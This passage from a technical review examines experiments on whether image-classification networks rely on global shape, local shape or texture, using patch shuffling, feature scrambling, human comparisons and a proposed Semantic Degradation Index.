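| No shuffling | 74.10 | 23.49 | 1.04 |
| Positions shuffled | 73.74 | 74.07 | – |
| Maps shuffled | 67.80 | – | 67.56 |

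A network trained with shuffled positions was as accurate as the ordinary one. Fan and colleagues conclude that spatial information in the later layers is not necessary for good accuracy. A network can learn to do without this information, but the ordinary network, which had never trained with shuffling, depended on something that the shuffle destroyed. Its accuracy fell from 74.10% to 23.49% when positions were shuffled.

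Each feature map was shuffled in its own random order, so the shuffle also separated features that belonged to the same place. For example, a round outline in one map and black at the same position in another might together indicate a pupil. After the shuffle, the outline and the colour are in different places. The fall to 23.49% therefore does not separate the effect of losing the object's layout from the effect of losing these local combinations.

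Accuracy declined slowly as Fan and colleagues extended the shuffling towards the input, retraining the network each time. It was 71.44% with 54% of the layers shuffled and 57.05% with 77% shuffled. Shuffling only one layer had about the same effect as shuffling that layer and all later layers, so the later layers could not undo the effect of the first shuffle.

The small images of CIFAR-100 make this result easier to achieve, because by the later layers an image 32 pixels wide has shrunk to a map with very few positions. The standard ResNet-50 would have reduced it to a single position, where shuffling has no effect, so the researchers altered the design to keep a four-by-four map. On full-size ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 tolerated much less shuffling. Shuffling only the last 6% of its layers lowered accuracy from 75.47% to 74.68%. Shuffling the last 8% of VGG-16's layers raised its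 accuracy slightly, from 72.96% to 73.51%.

Fan and colleagues also tested a "patch-wise spatial shuffle". Unlike patch shuffling, it leaves the patches of an activation map in place and moves the values within each one. In the first layers, accuracy fell quickly as the patches grew, but in later layers patch size made little difference. A ResNet-50 trained on images scrambled within patches of 4 by 4 pixels lost only 4 percentage points of accuracy. When the values could move anywhere in the image, ResNet-50 still reached 40.76% and VGG-16 reached 16.02%, compared with 1% for guessing.

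A detection experiment shows that the shuffled layers had lost information about where an object was, but kept enough to identify it. The researchers trained two detectors from scratch, one of them with shuffling in the last layer of its ResNet-50. The shuffled detector gave the right class for 73.7% of its predictions and the ordinary one for 73.3%. But the shuffled detector gave the right class with a badly placed box for 28.4% of its predictions, twice the ordinary detector's 14.2%.

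### Scrambling features between two networks

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, kept local combinations together. Their method, which also avoids the cuts and false edges of patch shuffling, works as follows:

1. Train a CNN with a limited receptive field to classify images. This is the base network.
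2. Freeze its weights, and remove the averaging step and the classifier.
3. Train a second network on the base network's output. Its three-by-three grids combine features from neighbouring positions, and its receptive field covers the whole image.
4. Move the features to random positions before they reach the second network. All the features from one position move together.

The base network always processes an intact image, but the second network still receives features with unusual neighbours, such as sky features next to paw features.

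The researchers built base networks with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels. They call these fields "effective", following *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017), but they mean the theoretical field, which is every pixel that can influence a unit. They used three image collections: ImageNet, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and Sketchy, which contains 75,471 line drawings of 125 kinds of object. Farahat and colleagues published the same findings in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2023.

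Adding the second network improved accuracy a lot on the drawings when the base network had a small receptive field, and only a little on the photographs. Two controls suggest the improvement came from how the features were arranged. A second network that processed each position separately was hardly better than the base network alone, so extra depth was not the cause. A second network that learned from features in one fixed random order gave a smaller improvement on the drawings and none on the photographs.

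The researchers then took the second networks trained on correctly ordered features and scrambled the features only at test time, which is closer to ordinary patch shuffling. Accuracy fell steeply on the drawings, less on ImageNet and least on the animals. The losses were largest for base networks with small receptive fields. A feature covering 11 pixels might be a short curve, which means little without its neighbours, while one covering 95 pixels might be a whole wheel.

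Accuracy fell much less when the features moved only among neighbouring positions. Farahat and colleagues infer that the larger loss comes from the broken global arrangement and is not a side effect of scrambling. The control shows that moving features is not harmful in itself, but it is weaker evidence about global arrangement, because features that move a short distance also end up beside more familiar neighbours. A second network that only combined features into medium-sized parts would also lose more accuracy from global scrambling than from local scrambling.

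Farahat and colleagues' other results suggest that the networks use parts of that size. Even on the drawings, increasing the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels, a square covering about 4% of the image, made little difference. They conclude that CNNs can use the relations between separate features to build parts of intermediate size, but they found no evidence that the networks captured an object's global shape.

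Scrambling also affected some ImageNet classes much more than others. For each class, the researchers took a score that counts both missed objects and false alarms, and divided its value after scrambling by its value before. With 11-pixel receptive fields, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet and from 0.61 to 0.96 on the animals. Scores fell least for zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, and most for water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. An average over ImageNet therefore combines classes for which a CNN hardly needs the arrangement with classes it can barely recognize without it.

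### When activations and accuracy disagree

In Farahat and colleagues' test, scrambling changed only the positions of the base network's activations, yet accuracy fell, so the cause must lie in the layers above. The same reasoning would apply if a study of ordinary patch shuffling found that accuracy fell while one layer's activations, once put back in order, were stable. Cutting up the image would have left that layer's features intact, and the later layers would depend on how those features are arranged.

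The reasoning is less secure when the activations are only nearly stable, because a small change can alter the answer. Suppose a layer has two features with activations (3, 4), and class A's score exceeds class B's by 1.4 times the first activation minus the second, which is 0.2. If shuffling changes the activations to (2.8, 4), the difference becomes −0.08 and the answer changes from A to B, although the cosine similarity between the original and shuffled activations is 0.999.

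Conversely, a layer's activations can change a lot while accuracy stays the same. If the lead depends only on the first feature, and shuffling changes the activations from (3, 4) to (3, 0), the cosine similarity drops to 0.6 but the answer is unaffected. The second feature might have responded to the arrangement of the parts, in which case the network has information about global structure that it does not need for this decision. Or it might have responded to something unrelated to the object that the seams disturbed. Drawing the grid lines on an unshuffled image and measuring the activations again would help distinguish these explanations.

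### Comparisons across training regimes

Studies that compare activations on intact and patch-shuffled images across training regimes are hard to find. Chen and colleagues counted the types of units in adversarially trained networks, but only by what they detect in intact images. The closest experiments rearrange images in ways other than patch shuffling.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and made two disrupted versions of each by texture synthesis, the method that Brendel and Bethge had used. They ran all three images through a network and found the one whose final-layer activations had the greatest average cosine distance from those of the other two. The network passes if this is the original photograph, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

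| Network or people | Original picked out (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 69.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 52.6 |
| Vision transformer, masked autoencoder | 93.7 |
| People | 85.5 |

Of the networks compared, the one trained on stylised images had the strongest preference for shape in the cue-conflict test, but it did worse here than the ordinary network. Wen and colleagues conclude that this training teaches a network to ignore style while still relying on local detail. Vision transformers trained with labels had no clear advantage over CNNs, and the masked autoencoder did better than people, so the training objective seems to matter more than the architecture.

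The test has a weakness that particularly affects the stylised network. The original stands out only if the network gives the two disrupted versions similar activations, but these versions share texture and not layout, since each starts from different random noise. A network that responded only to layout might produce about equally different activations for all three images, and so score badly despite being very sensitive to global structure. The masked autoencoder's high score is also ambiguous, because both disrupted versions may contain traces of the synthesis that the original lacks.

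Doshi and colleagues avoided the problem of synthesis traces by using visual anagrams, in which the same 16 squares form two different objects. They compared the activations for three kinds of picture pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind: the same squares forming different objects, different squares forming different objects, and different squares forming the same kind of object. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same squares had the most similar activations in every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on images with captions, this was true only in the earlier layers. Just past the middle of the network, the activations for pictures of the same kind of object started to become more similar, and by the end, sharing the same squares made no difference to how similar two pictures' activations were.

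Among 86 networks, the ones that named more of the anagrams correctly had final activations that depended less on shared squares (correlation −0.70) and more on the kind of object (0.80). Some correlation is expected, since a network cannot give two pictures different names if its last layer represents them identically. The layer-by-layer comparison is more informative because it shows where in the network the arrangement of the squares starts to affect the activations.

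Adversarial training and training on stylised images strengthen a network's preference for shape when cues conflict, but they brought little or no improvement on the anagrams. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' result for the stylised network. In the anagram test, ignoring texture cannot hurt a network that uses layout.

Doshi and colleagues also limited attention in a trained transformer, DINOv2, one layer at a time, so that each token could draw only on tokens one or two places away. In the middle layers, this substantially changed the class token and lowered the anagram score. Blocking the nearby tokens instead had little or no effect. A transformer trained with labels, which had named both pictures in far fewer of the anagram pairs, depended less on distant tokens.

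## Modern training recipes compared with human observers

Most of the experiments so far compared networks with one another, and claims about what people can see in a shuffled photograph were often based on a few printed examples. Burgert and colleagues tested people and twelve networks on the same shuffled photographs. Two of the networks are ResNet-50s, one trained with a basic recipe and the other with a modern one, so the study also measures how much training can change the result when the architecture stays the same.

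### Twenty people and 800 photographs

The researchers took 800 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and aeroplane. Twenty people took part. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the participant's gaze, followed by the photograph for 200 milliseconds and then a burst of visual noise, which limits after-images. The participant clicked on one of the 16 category labels or on "not clear". After every 100 trials, the researchers checked attention by asking participants to click on a particular wrong label, and kept results only from people who passed.

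Each participant saw a photograph only once, in one of five versions:

- intact
- shuffled at k = 3, which Burgert and colleagues call suppression of global shape
- shuffled at k = 6, which they call suppression of local shape
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, which blurs fine detail but keeps strong edges, to suppress texture
- converted to greyscale, to suppress colour

On a 224-pixel image, the patches are about 75 pixels wide at k = 3 and 37 at k = 6. If the researchers spread the five versions evenly across participants, four people saw each version of each photograph, which would match the four values per group in their statistical tests.

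The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers converted their outputs to the 16 categories by adding up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category. They accepted a category as the network's answer only if its total was above 0.5. If no category passed that threshold, the network gave no valid answer, much like a person who clicked "not clear".

### Scores for people and networks

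The table gives relative accuracy, except in the last column, which is plain accuracy on intact images.

| | k = 3 | k = 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.881 |
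| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 | 0.856 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.910 | 0.961 | 0.934 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.929 |
| DeiT | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 | 0.932 |
| Swin | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.936 |

The first five networks are CNNs and the last four are transformers. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and the others learned mainly from labelled images. The scores for people and the basic ResNet-50 in one table of the paper's appendix must be relative accuracies, although the table presents them as plain accuracies. Otherwise, people would have done better in greyscale than on the intact photographs.

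People named about 74% of the photographs correctly at k = 6, after seeing each for a fifth of a second. Qin and colleagues had treated shuffled images as unrecognisable to people, and had made their negative examples with almost the same grids, k = 7 and then k = 6. The result counts against that assumption, although choosing among 16 labels is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition* (2022), whose tests included shuffled grids, also found people robust to extreme changes in images.

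A small loss of accuracy at k = 3 does not mean that an observer makes little use of global shape. People lost only 3.5% of their accuracy, compared with 17% for the basic ResNet-50, yet they overwhelmingly follow shape in the cue-conflict test. They probably lost so little because a patch a third of the image wide often contains a whole head or wheel, which is enough for them to choose among 16 categories.

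CLIP came closest to people in three of the four tests, and at k = 6 it almost matched them. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions makes a network's internal representations more like those of people. The other transformers in the table weaken that explanation. DeiT has as many weights as CLIP and learned from ImageNet labels alone, yet it kept 0.730 of its accuracy at k = 6, compared with 0.758 for CLIP. The remaining difference may come from the captions or from CLIP's much larger collection of training images. Exposure time also affects how close the match is, because the networks had no time limit and people might well have recognised more of the photographs if they had looked for longer.

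The transformers did not benefit from whole tokens in this test, because the edges of the 75-pixel and 37-pixel patches cut through many of the 16-pixel tokens.

### One architecture and two recipes

The two ResNet-50s have the same layers and number of weights (25.6 million), take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and were trained only on ImageNet. The difference between them at k = 6 (0.276 versus 0.618) is therefore the clearest evidence in the study that training alone can change how well a network withstands shuffling. Comparing ResNet-50 with CLIP or Swin changes the architecture and training data as well as the recipe. The EfficientNet was also trained on 300 million additional images and takes larger images.

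A training recipe can favor one architecture over another, so using the same recipe for both does not make a comparison between them fair. The modern recipe comes from *ResNet strikes back*, in which Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate on ImageNet with the first recipe (79.9% to 79.6%), while DeiT-S was more accurate with the second (80.4% to 79.2%). Keeping the architecture fixed avoids this problem.

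The two recipes for ResNet-50 differ in almost every respect.

| | Basic | Modern |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training images | 100 | 600 |
| Images per training step | 256 | 2,048 |
| Method of adjusting the weights | SGD | LAMB |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Changes to training images | Random crops, mirroring | Random crops, mirroring, RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix |
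| Accuracy on ImageNet | 74.2% | 80.4% |

RandAugment applies random distortions, for example to contrast or sharpness. Mixup blends two photographs by overlaying one transparently on the other. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. The modern recipe also softens the labels slightly and sometimes skips layers during training. Both discourage the network from memorising its training images.

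The change of loss affects how the network learns from the mixed images. With ordinary cross-entropy, the class probabilities must sum to 1, so an image that is part dog and part truck is labelled as, say, 70% dog and 30% truck. Wightman and colleagues instead train the network to predict each class separately, and they label both the dog and the truck as fully present even when the image contains only a fragment of each.

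This loss also makes the 0.5 threshold a poor fit for the modern ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues convert the network's scores into probabilities that sum to 1, but the network was not trained to produce such probabilities. Its total for the right category may fall below 0.5 even when that category is clearly ahead of the others. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring without the threshold, accepting the highest-scoring answer whatever its probability.

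| | k = 3, threshold | k = 3, highest score | k = 6, threshold | k = 6, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.276 | 0.361 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.618 | 0.665 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.979 | 0.647 | 0.748 |

Without the threshold, the gap between the two ResNet-50s at k = 6 shrinks from 34 points to 30, so the scoring rule explains little of it. The rule matters more for the comparison with people. ConvNeXtV2, a newer version of ConvNeXt, reaches 0.748 without the threshold, almost as high as people's 0.763. But people could answer "not clear", and might have scored higher if they too had been forced to guess.

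In a separate test at k = 4, the basic ResNet-50 kept 0.548 of its accuracy and the modern one kept 0.837. This 29-point difference is as large as many effects that researchers have attributed to a network learning shape. For example, Mummadi and colleagues found that training on stylised images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy at k = 4 by 29 points. The modern recipe was designed only to raise accuracy on ordinary photographs. Any study that compares a specially trained network with a standard one therefore needs to keep the rest of the recipe the same for both, because other differences in the recipe could hide or exaggerate the effect.

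### Which part of the recipe matters

Burgert and colleagues did not add the parts of the modern recipe one at a time, so their results don't show what caused the improvement. Longer training or higher general accuracy could explain some of it. In Zhang and Zhu's experiment, an ordinary network with lower accuracy also lost more under shuffling. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from 100 different random starting points, using a shorter version of the recipe, and the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy was only 0.1 points. They did not test these networks on shuffled images, where the scores might vary more.

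The obvious possible causes are the alterations that cut up the training images. One is Cutout, which removes random rectangles. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) lists several variants, including Random Erasing. It is unclear whether the modern ResNet-50 was trained with Cutout or any of its variants. Burgert and colleagues list Random Erasing among its settings, with a probability of 0.25, but the original recipe by Wightman and colleagues does not include Random Erasing and leaves out Cutout by default. Burgert and colleagues compiled their list from papers, code and web pages, and warn that no central record exists.

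CutMix is in both lists, and it resembles patch shuffling more closely than Cutout does. It creates straight false edges with unrelated content on either side, and it often leaves only part of an object visible. Eight of the twelve networks were trained with CutMix, according to the settings that Burgert and colleagues list. At k = 6, these eight kept between 0.437 and 0.758 of their accuracy, while the four trained without it kept between 0.217 and 0.423. The scores do not divide this way between networks trained with and without erased rectangles. MobileNetV3 was trained with them and had the lowest score, while ConvNeXtV2 was trained on ImageNet labels without them and scored 0.647.

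This pattern is suggestive at best because there are only twelve networks, those trained with CutMix also tend to have newer architectures, and some of the listed settings may be wrong. But the experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Patch Mixing, which replaces scattered squares rather than one rectangle as CutMix does, improved a ConvNeXt's accuracy on shuffled images by more than 20 points at fine grids.

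CutMix could help in at least two ways. It may make false edges familiar, so that they no longer mislead the network. Or it may teach the network to recognise an object from whichever part is visible, so that it can use more of the fragments in a shuffled image. The second explanation fits the theoretical analysis in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* of how the two methods can help a network learn features that seldom occur in the training images. It also fits a test in the paper that introduced the method, *CutMix* (2019). Networks trained with CutMix became much better at recognising objects with the centre or the surroundings blacked out, although their training images contained no blacked-out areas. Mixup, which blends whole photographs without cutting them, helped only slightly.

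### Grid lines on unshuffled photographs

To find out how much of the damage comes from false edges, Burgert and colleagues shuffled each image and copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the joins onto the unshuffled photograph. The result looks like the original seen through a thin grid, with every part of the object still in place.

The table compares the relative accuracy of three networks on these images and on fully shuffled ones. The last column shows the drop in relative accuracy caused by the lines divided by the drop caused by shuffling.

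| | k | Grid lines only | Shuffled | Loss from lines as a share of loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic | 2 | 0.950 | 0.921 | 63% |
| | 4 | 0.809 | 0.548 | 42% |
| | 8 | 0.540 | 0.069 | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 2 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 85% |
| | 4 | 0.870 | 0.837 | 80% |
| | 8 | 0.554 | 0.344 | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 53% |
| | 4 | 0.957 | 0.859 | 30% |
| | 8 | 0.911 | 0.347 | 14% |

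Shuffling did more harm than the lines in every case, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that false edges alone do not explain the losses. That is correct, but the lines did a great deal of harm to both ResNet-50s. At k = 8 they cost each network about 45% of its accuracy with every part of the object still in its place. For the modern ResNet-50 at k = 4, the lines alone produced four fifths as much loss as the full shuffle. (The percentages at k = 2 mean little, because the losses are so small.)

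These shares do not measure the seams' contribution exactly. A line two pixels wide has an edge on each side, while two shuffled patches meet at a single edge, so the lines may disturb a network more than the seams do. At k = 8, the lines also cover about 12% of the image. Burgert and colleagues note that the lines slightly interrupt the object's contours, so the control includes some damage to shape. And when one kind of damage has removed most of a network's accuracy, there is less for a second kind to remove, so the two losses need not add up.

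The control also bears on why the modern recipe helps. At k = 8, the two ResNet-50s scored almost the same on images with grid lines (0.540 and 0.554), but the modern one scored far higher on shuffled images (0.344 against 0.069). At k = 4, the modern recipe improved the score by 6 points with grid lines and by 29 points with shuffling. Tolerance of thin lines therefore cannot explain most of the improvement on shuffled images. The modern network may still have adapted to the edges that CutMix produces, where two large areas meet directly.

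ConvNeXtV2 kept 0.911 of its accuracy at k = 8 with the lines alone, but only 0.347 with shuffling, about the same as the modern ResNet-50. Nearly all of its loss from shuffling must therefore come from something other than the lines. The network was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which may have made it less sensitive to the lines.

The same control would be useful for adversarially trained networks, which seem especially sensitive to contours. The basic ResNet-50 lost only 5% of its accuracy when the two lines of a k = 2 grid were added, while Zhang and Zhu's most strongly trained network lost 42% of its correct answers under a k = 2 shuffle. But these results come from different images and classes, and none of the three networks in the control had adversarial training.

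Grid lines do not reproduce all the other effects of shuffling. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* notes that shuffling can also mix pieces of the object with pieces of the background. Because of this mixing and the seams, the paper uses a rebuilt set of the 800 photographs, with the images bent smoothly instead of cut.

### How the choice of photographs affects the scores

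Most of the 800 photographs were included because a ResNet-50 had classified them confidently. This selection favored the basic ResNet-50, which scored 95.4% on intact images, more than any other network, although nearly all of the others are more accurate on ImageNet as a whole.

This selection could lower the basic network's relative accuracy. If the network classified some of the intact photographs correctly by luck, its intact score is too high, and dividing by that score makes its relative accuracy too low. The effect is small, however. The basic network classified about 26% of the images correctly at k = 6. If its true accuracy on intact images had been 90%, its relative accuracy would have been 0.29 instead of 0.276, still less than half of the modern network's 0.618. The selection could also raise the basic network's relative accuracy, because a photograph that it classifies confidently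 can lose more evidence before the answer changes.

The selection matters more for how far the results apply to other photographs. Images that a network classifies confidently probably show a single, clear object, and people named 97% of the intact photographs correctly. If the object were small or partly hidden, a single patch would provide less evidence, and both people and networks might rely more on the surrounding layout.

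### What "local shape" includes

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, because accuracy falls sharply between k = 3 and k = 6 but much less when they smooth away texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* disputes whether the losses from two such different manipulations can be compared. The sharp fall does imply that the basic ResNet-50 uses features that fit in a patch 75 pixels wide but not in one 37 pixels wide, though it is harder to establish that those features are shapes.

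At k = 6, where patches are 37 pixels wide, only about 2.5% of 33-pixel windows remain uncut according to the seam formula, compared with 44% at k = 3. For 17-pixel windows, the figures are 37% and 71%. A BagNet with 33-pixel windows could therefore lose much of its accuracy at k = 6 whatever its windows detect. The lost evidence would include local shapes, such as a flamingo's beak, and other cues, such as the combination of skin and greenish background that helped BagNets identify tench.

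Fine texture, such as fur, should survive the cuts better than a part with a definite form, such as an eye, which may be useless as evidence once it is cut in half. The results for individual classes support this. Burgert and colleagues found a mean relative accuracy of 0.24 at k = 6 across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classes that were unusually resistant to shuffling include corn, bookstalls, spiders' webs, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, most of which have a repeated pattern or little definite form. Zebras were also among the classes that lost least when Farahat and colleagues scrambled features between two networks.

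So fine repeated texture is probably not what most classes lose at k = 6. They may lose local shape, but there are other candidates. Coarse patterns, such as the blotches on a giraffe, can be too large for a patch 37 pixels wide. The shuffle can also split the boundary between an object and its usual surroundings, or a particular combination of colours. Whether a feature survives the shuffle depends on its size.

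Burgert and colleagues rotated each patch in place as an alternative to shuffling and got similar results for photographs. Like shuffling, rotation disrupts any feature that crosses a patch boundary, whether or not it is a shape, so it does not isolate the effect of losing shape.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s with the basic recipe on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images. The photographs included ImageNet, flowers and pets. The medical images included tissue samples, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The aerial and satellite images showed land such as farmland and beaches. The researchers plotted relative accuracy, rescaled to allow for lucky guesses.

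Shuffling reduced accuracy in all three groups, most of all for ordinary photographs. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy in all the medical collections except the chest X-rays, which have no colour. The networks for satellite images were the most sensitive to smoothing and also became notably less accurate without colour. Burgert and colleagues conclude that what a network relies on depends on the kind of image as well as the network's architecture and training.

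The losses under shuffling may be smaller simply because of what the images show. Farmland has no parts in a fixed arrangement, so a shuffled picture of it still looks much like farmland, and tissue samples are similar. The networks may have had little global structure to learn, so the result need not reflect a general preference for texture or colour. Rotating the patches in place gave much the same results, except that the networks for skin lesions and blood cells were less affected by rotation than by shuffling, perhaps because lesions and cells have no natural orientation.

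Differences in training complicate the comparison. In the main experiment, the networks for the smaller photograph collections started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with the starting weights swapped. Satellite networks that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 7% more under shape suppression and up to 20% less when the researchers removed texture or colour. The medical results were mixed, but the network for blood cells became more sensitive to shuffling, especially at fine grids such as k = 8.

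Networks trained on photographs from random weights lost more accuracy than the others at coarse grids, but in several collections they lost less at fine ones. The flower network kept a comparatively large share of its accuracy even under heavy shuffling. Burgert and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on texture and colour once shuffling has destroyed the shapes, which is plausible for flowers. But this network was also much less accurate on intact images, at 51.9% compared with 92.3% for the one that started from ImageNet weights. The photographs it could still classify may have been mainly of distinctively coloured flowers, and shuffling leaves colour unchanged.

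## Whether a larger drop means greater reliance

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely more on shape than on texture, because shuffling reduced the networks' accuracy more than smoothing did. In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues disputed this inference in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argue that the size of a drop depends both on how much a network relies on a kind of information and on how much of that information the manipulation destroys. When they tried to equalise how much information each manipulation destroyed, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from damage to shape.

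### Two causes of one drop

As a rough approximation, the argument can be written as a product:

loss of accuracy ≈ reliance × share of the information destroyed

A hypothetical network gets 60% of its accuracy from texture and 40% from shape. If shuffling destroys 90% of the shape information, the network loses 36% of its accuracy. If smoothing destroys 30% of the texture information, it loses 18%. Judged by these drops, shape would seem twice as important as texture, even though the network relies more on texture.

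Burgert and colleagues' manipulations were probably unequal in this way. By their scores, shuffling at k = 6 left 0.176 of the shape in a photograph, while smoothing with a bilateral filter left 0.521 of the texture. The two scores are also on different scales.

Jiang and colleagues move a photograph five pixels sideways to show that such scores can be misleading. The shape score falls sharply because edges are only a pixel or two wide and no longer line up with those in the original, but the object would be no harder for anyone to recognise. A low shape score is therefore a poor measure of how much harder the photograph has become to classify.

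### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues wanted a single scale for the damage done by any manipulation. Their Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, measures how much closer together the categories move when a manipulation alters the images. They calculate it without a neural network, on 800 photographs in 16 categories:

1. Shrink each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels. Divide it into regions in three ways: the whole image, a 2 × 2 grid and a 4 × 4 grid. This gives 21 regions.
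2. Describe each region, in each colour channel, with wavelets. These are small wave patterns of various sizes and directions, and each resulting number records how strongly one pattern is present at one place.
3. Use the intact photographs to put all these numbers on a common scale and compress them to at most 512 per photograph, keeping the combinations that vary most.
4. Find up to 15 combinations of the remaining numbers that best separate the 16 categories of intact photographs.
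5. Put the altered photographs through exactly the same steps, without refitting anything, and compare how well the categories separate.

To measure separation, write z for a photograph's position in the final space, μₖ for the average position of category k, nₖ for the number of photographs in it and μ for the average of all photographs. The between-class scatter is

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

and the within-class scatter is

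S_W = Σₖ Σ_{i in k} ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²

The ratio J = S_B / S_W is high when each category forms a tight cluster far from the others. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to S_W to avoid dividing by zero.) The index is then

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_intact

If blurring halves the ratio from 3 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.5. The SDI is 0 if a manipulation leaves the categories as separate as before.

### Blurring and bending at matched values

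Jiang and colleagues blurred the photographs to suppress texture and used grid distortion, instead of patch shuffling, to suppress shape. Grid distortion lays a grid over the image, moves the grid points by random amounts and stretches the pixels in between to fit. This bends contours without cutting them or creating seams.

Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of both manipulations and plotted each network's relative accuracy against the SDI. At similar SDI values, wherever the two ranges overlapped, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4 all kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape under these manipulations.

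The index may account for little of this reversal. Before matching anything, the researchers tested ten networks at one setting of each manipulation. The table gives their relative accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Blurred | Distorted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.13 | 72.27 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.42 | 74.52 |
| EfficientNet | 75.49 | 72.65 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.51 | 70.00 |
| MobileNetV4 | 70.96 | 72.09 |
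| Swin | 79.51 | 84.21 |
| BEiTv2 | 86.63 | 87.17 |
| DeiT3 | 93.47 | 85.27 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.07 | 78.36 |
| ViT, CLIP | 85.19 | 85.91 |

Four of the five CNNs already lost more from the blur before matching, so matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. The order reversed for the other four because the manipulations and settings differed from those in the 2025 study. A Gaussian blur replaced the gentler bilateral filter, and distortion replaced shuffling.

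The second replacement seems to matter a great deal. By the low-level scores, this distortion disrupts shape about as much as a k = 6 shuffle. It scores 0.223 for edge structure, compared with 0.205 for the shuffle, and even lower for matching gradients. Yet ConvNeXt kept 75% of its accuracy under this distortion and only 61% when Burgert and colleagues shuffled its images. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of ConvNeXt and different scoring rules. But it supports the claim that low-level scores are a poor guide to damage, and it suggests that shuffling does harm that this distortion does not. Cut features, false edges and pieces of background among pieces of the object could all contribute to that harm.

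The five transformers generally kept more accuracy than the CNNs. Under blur, they did better over most of the SDI range, and the gap grew as the damage increased. Under distortion, the two groups performed similarly until the damage became severe. The networks also differed in training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

Jiang and colleagues also used brain recordings from eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner. For each network, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's response to a photograph from the network's activations. They then gave the network a blurred or distorted copy and checked how well the same formula predicted the response to the original. The predictions worsened more for the CNNs than for the transformers. The people saw only intact photographs, so the result concerns the stability of the networks'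 activations and provides no evidence about how the brain responds to a distorted picture.

### What the index is sensitive to

The SDI may share the weakness that the five-pixel shift exposed. Each wavelet number belongs to a particular place in the image, and the description contains more than 147,000 of them per photograph before compression. Moving an ear a short distance changes many of these numbers, even if the ear remains clear. Calculating the SDI of the shifted photographs would be a simple way to check this.

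If the index is too sensitive to movement, the error probably favours the published conclusion. Distortion moves parts of the image and blurring does not, so the index would overstate the damage from distortion. At the same SDI, a distortion would then destroy less category information than a blur, and networks would keep more accuracy under distortion whatever they relied on.

The small number of photographs adds to the problem. Jiang and colleagues fit the space and measure the intact separation on the same 800 images. These can vary in at most 799 independent directions, and the compression keeps up to 512 of them. Even if the 16 category labels were assigned at random, the retained directions would capture about 512/799, or 64%, of the differences between the labels. The ratio J would then be roughly 0.64/0.36 ≈ 1.8, and meaningless categories would appear well separated. Part of J_intact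 may therefore reflect chance patterns in these photographs, and almost any alteration would destroy that part, whether or not it made the objects harder to recognise. Fitting the space on other photographs would avoid this.

Jiang and colleagues report that three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, so the exact formula for J matters less. This is weaker support for the choice of features, however.

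The SDI resembles the performance drop of a simple classifier trained on intact images, so comparing networks at equal SDI values amounts to comparing them with that classifier. The CNNs depended more on fine detail, relative to layout, than a set of wavelets fixed in place did. This is a narrower finding than a general reliance on texture.

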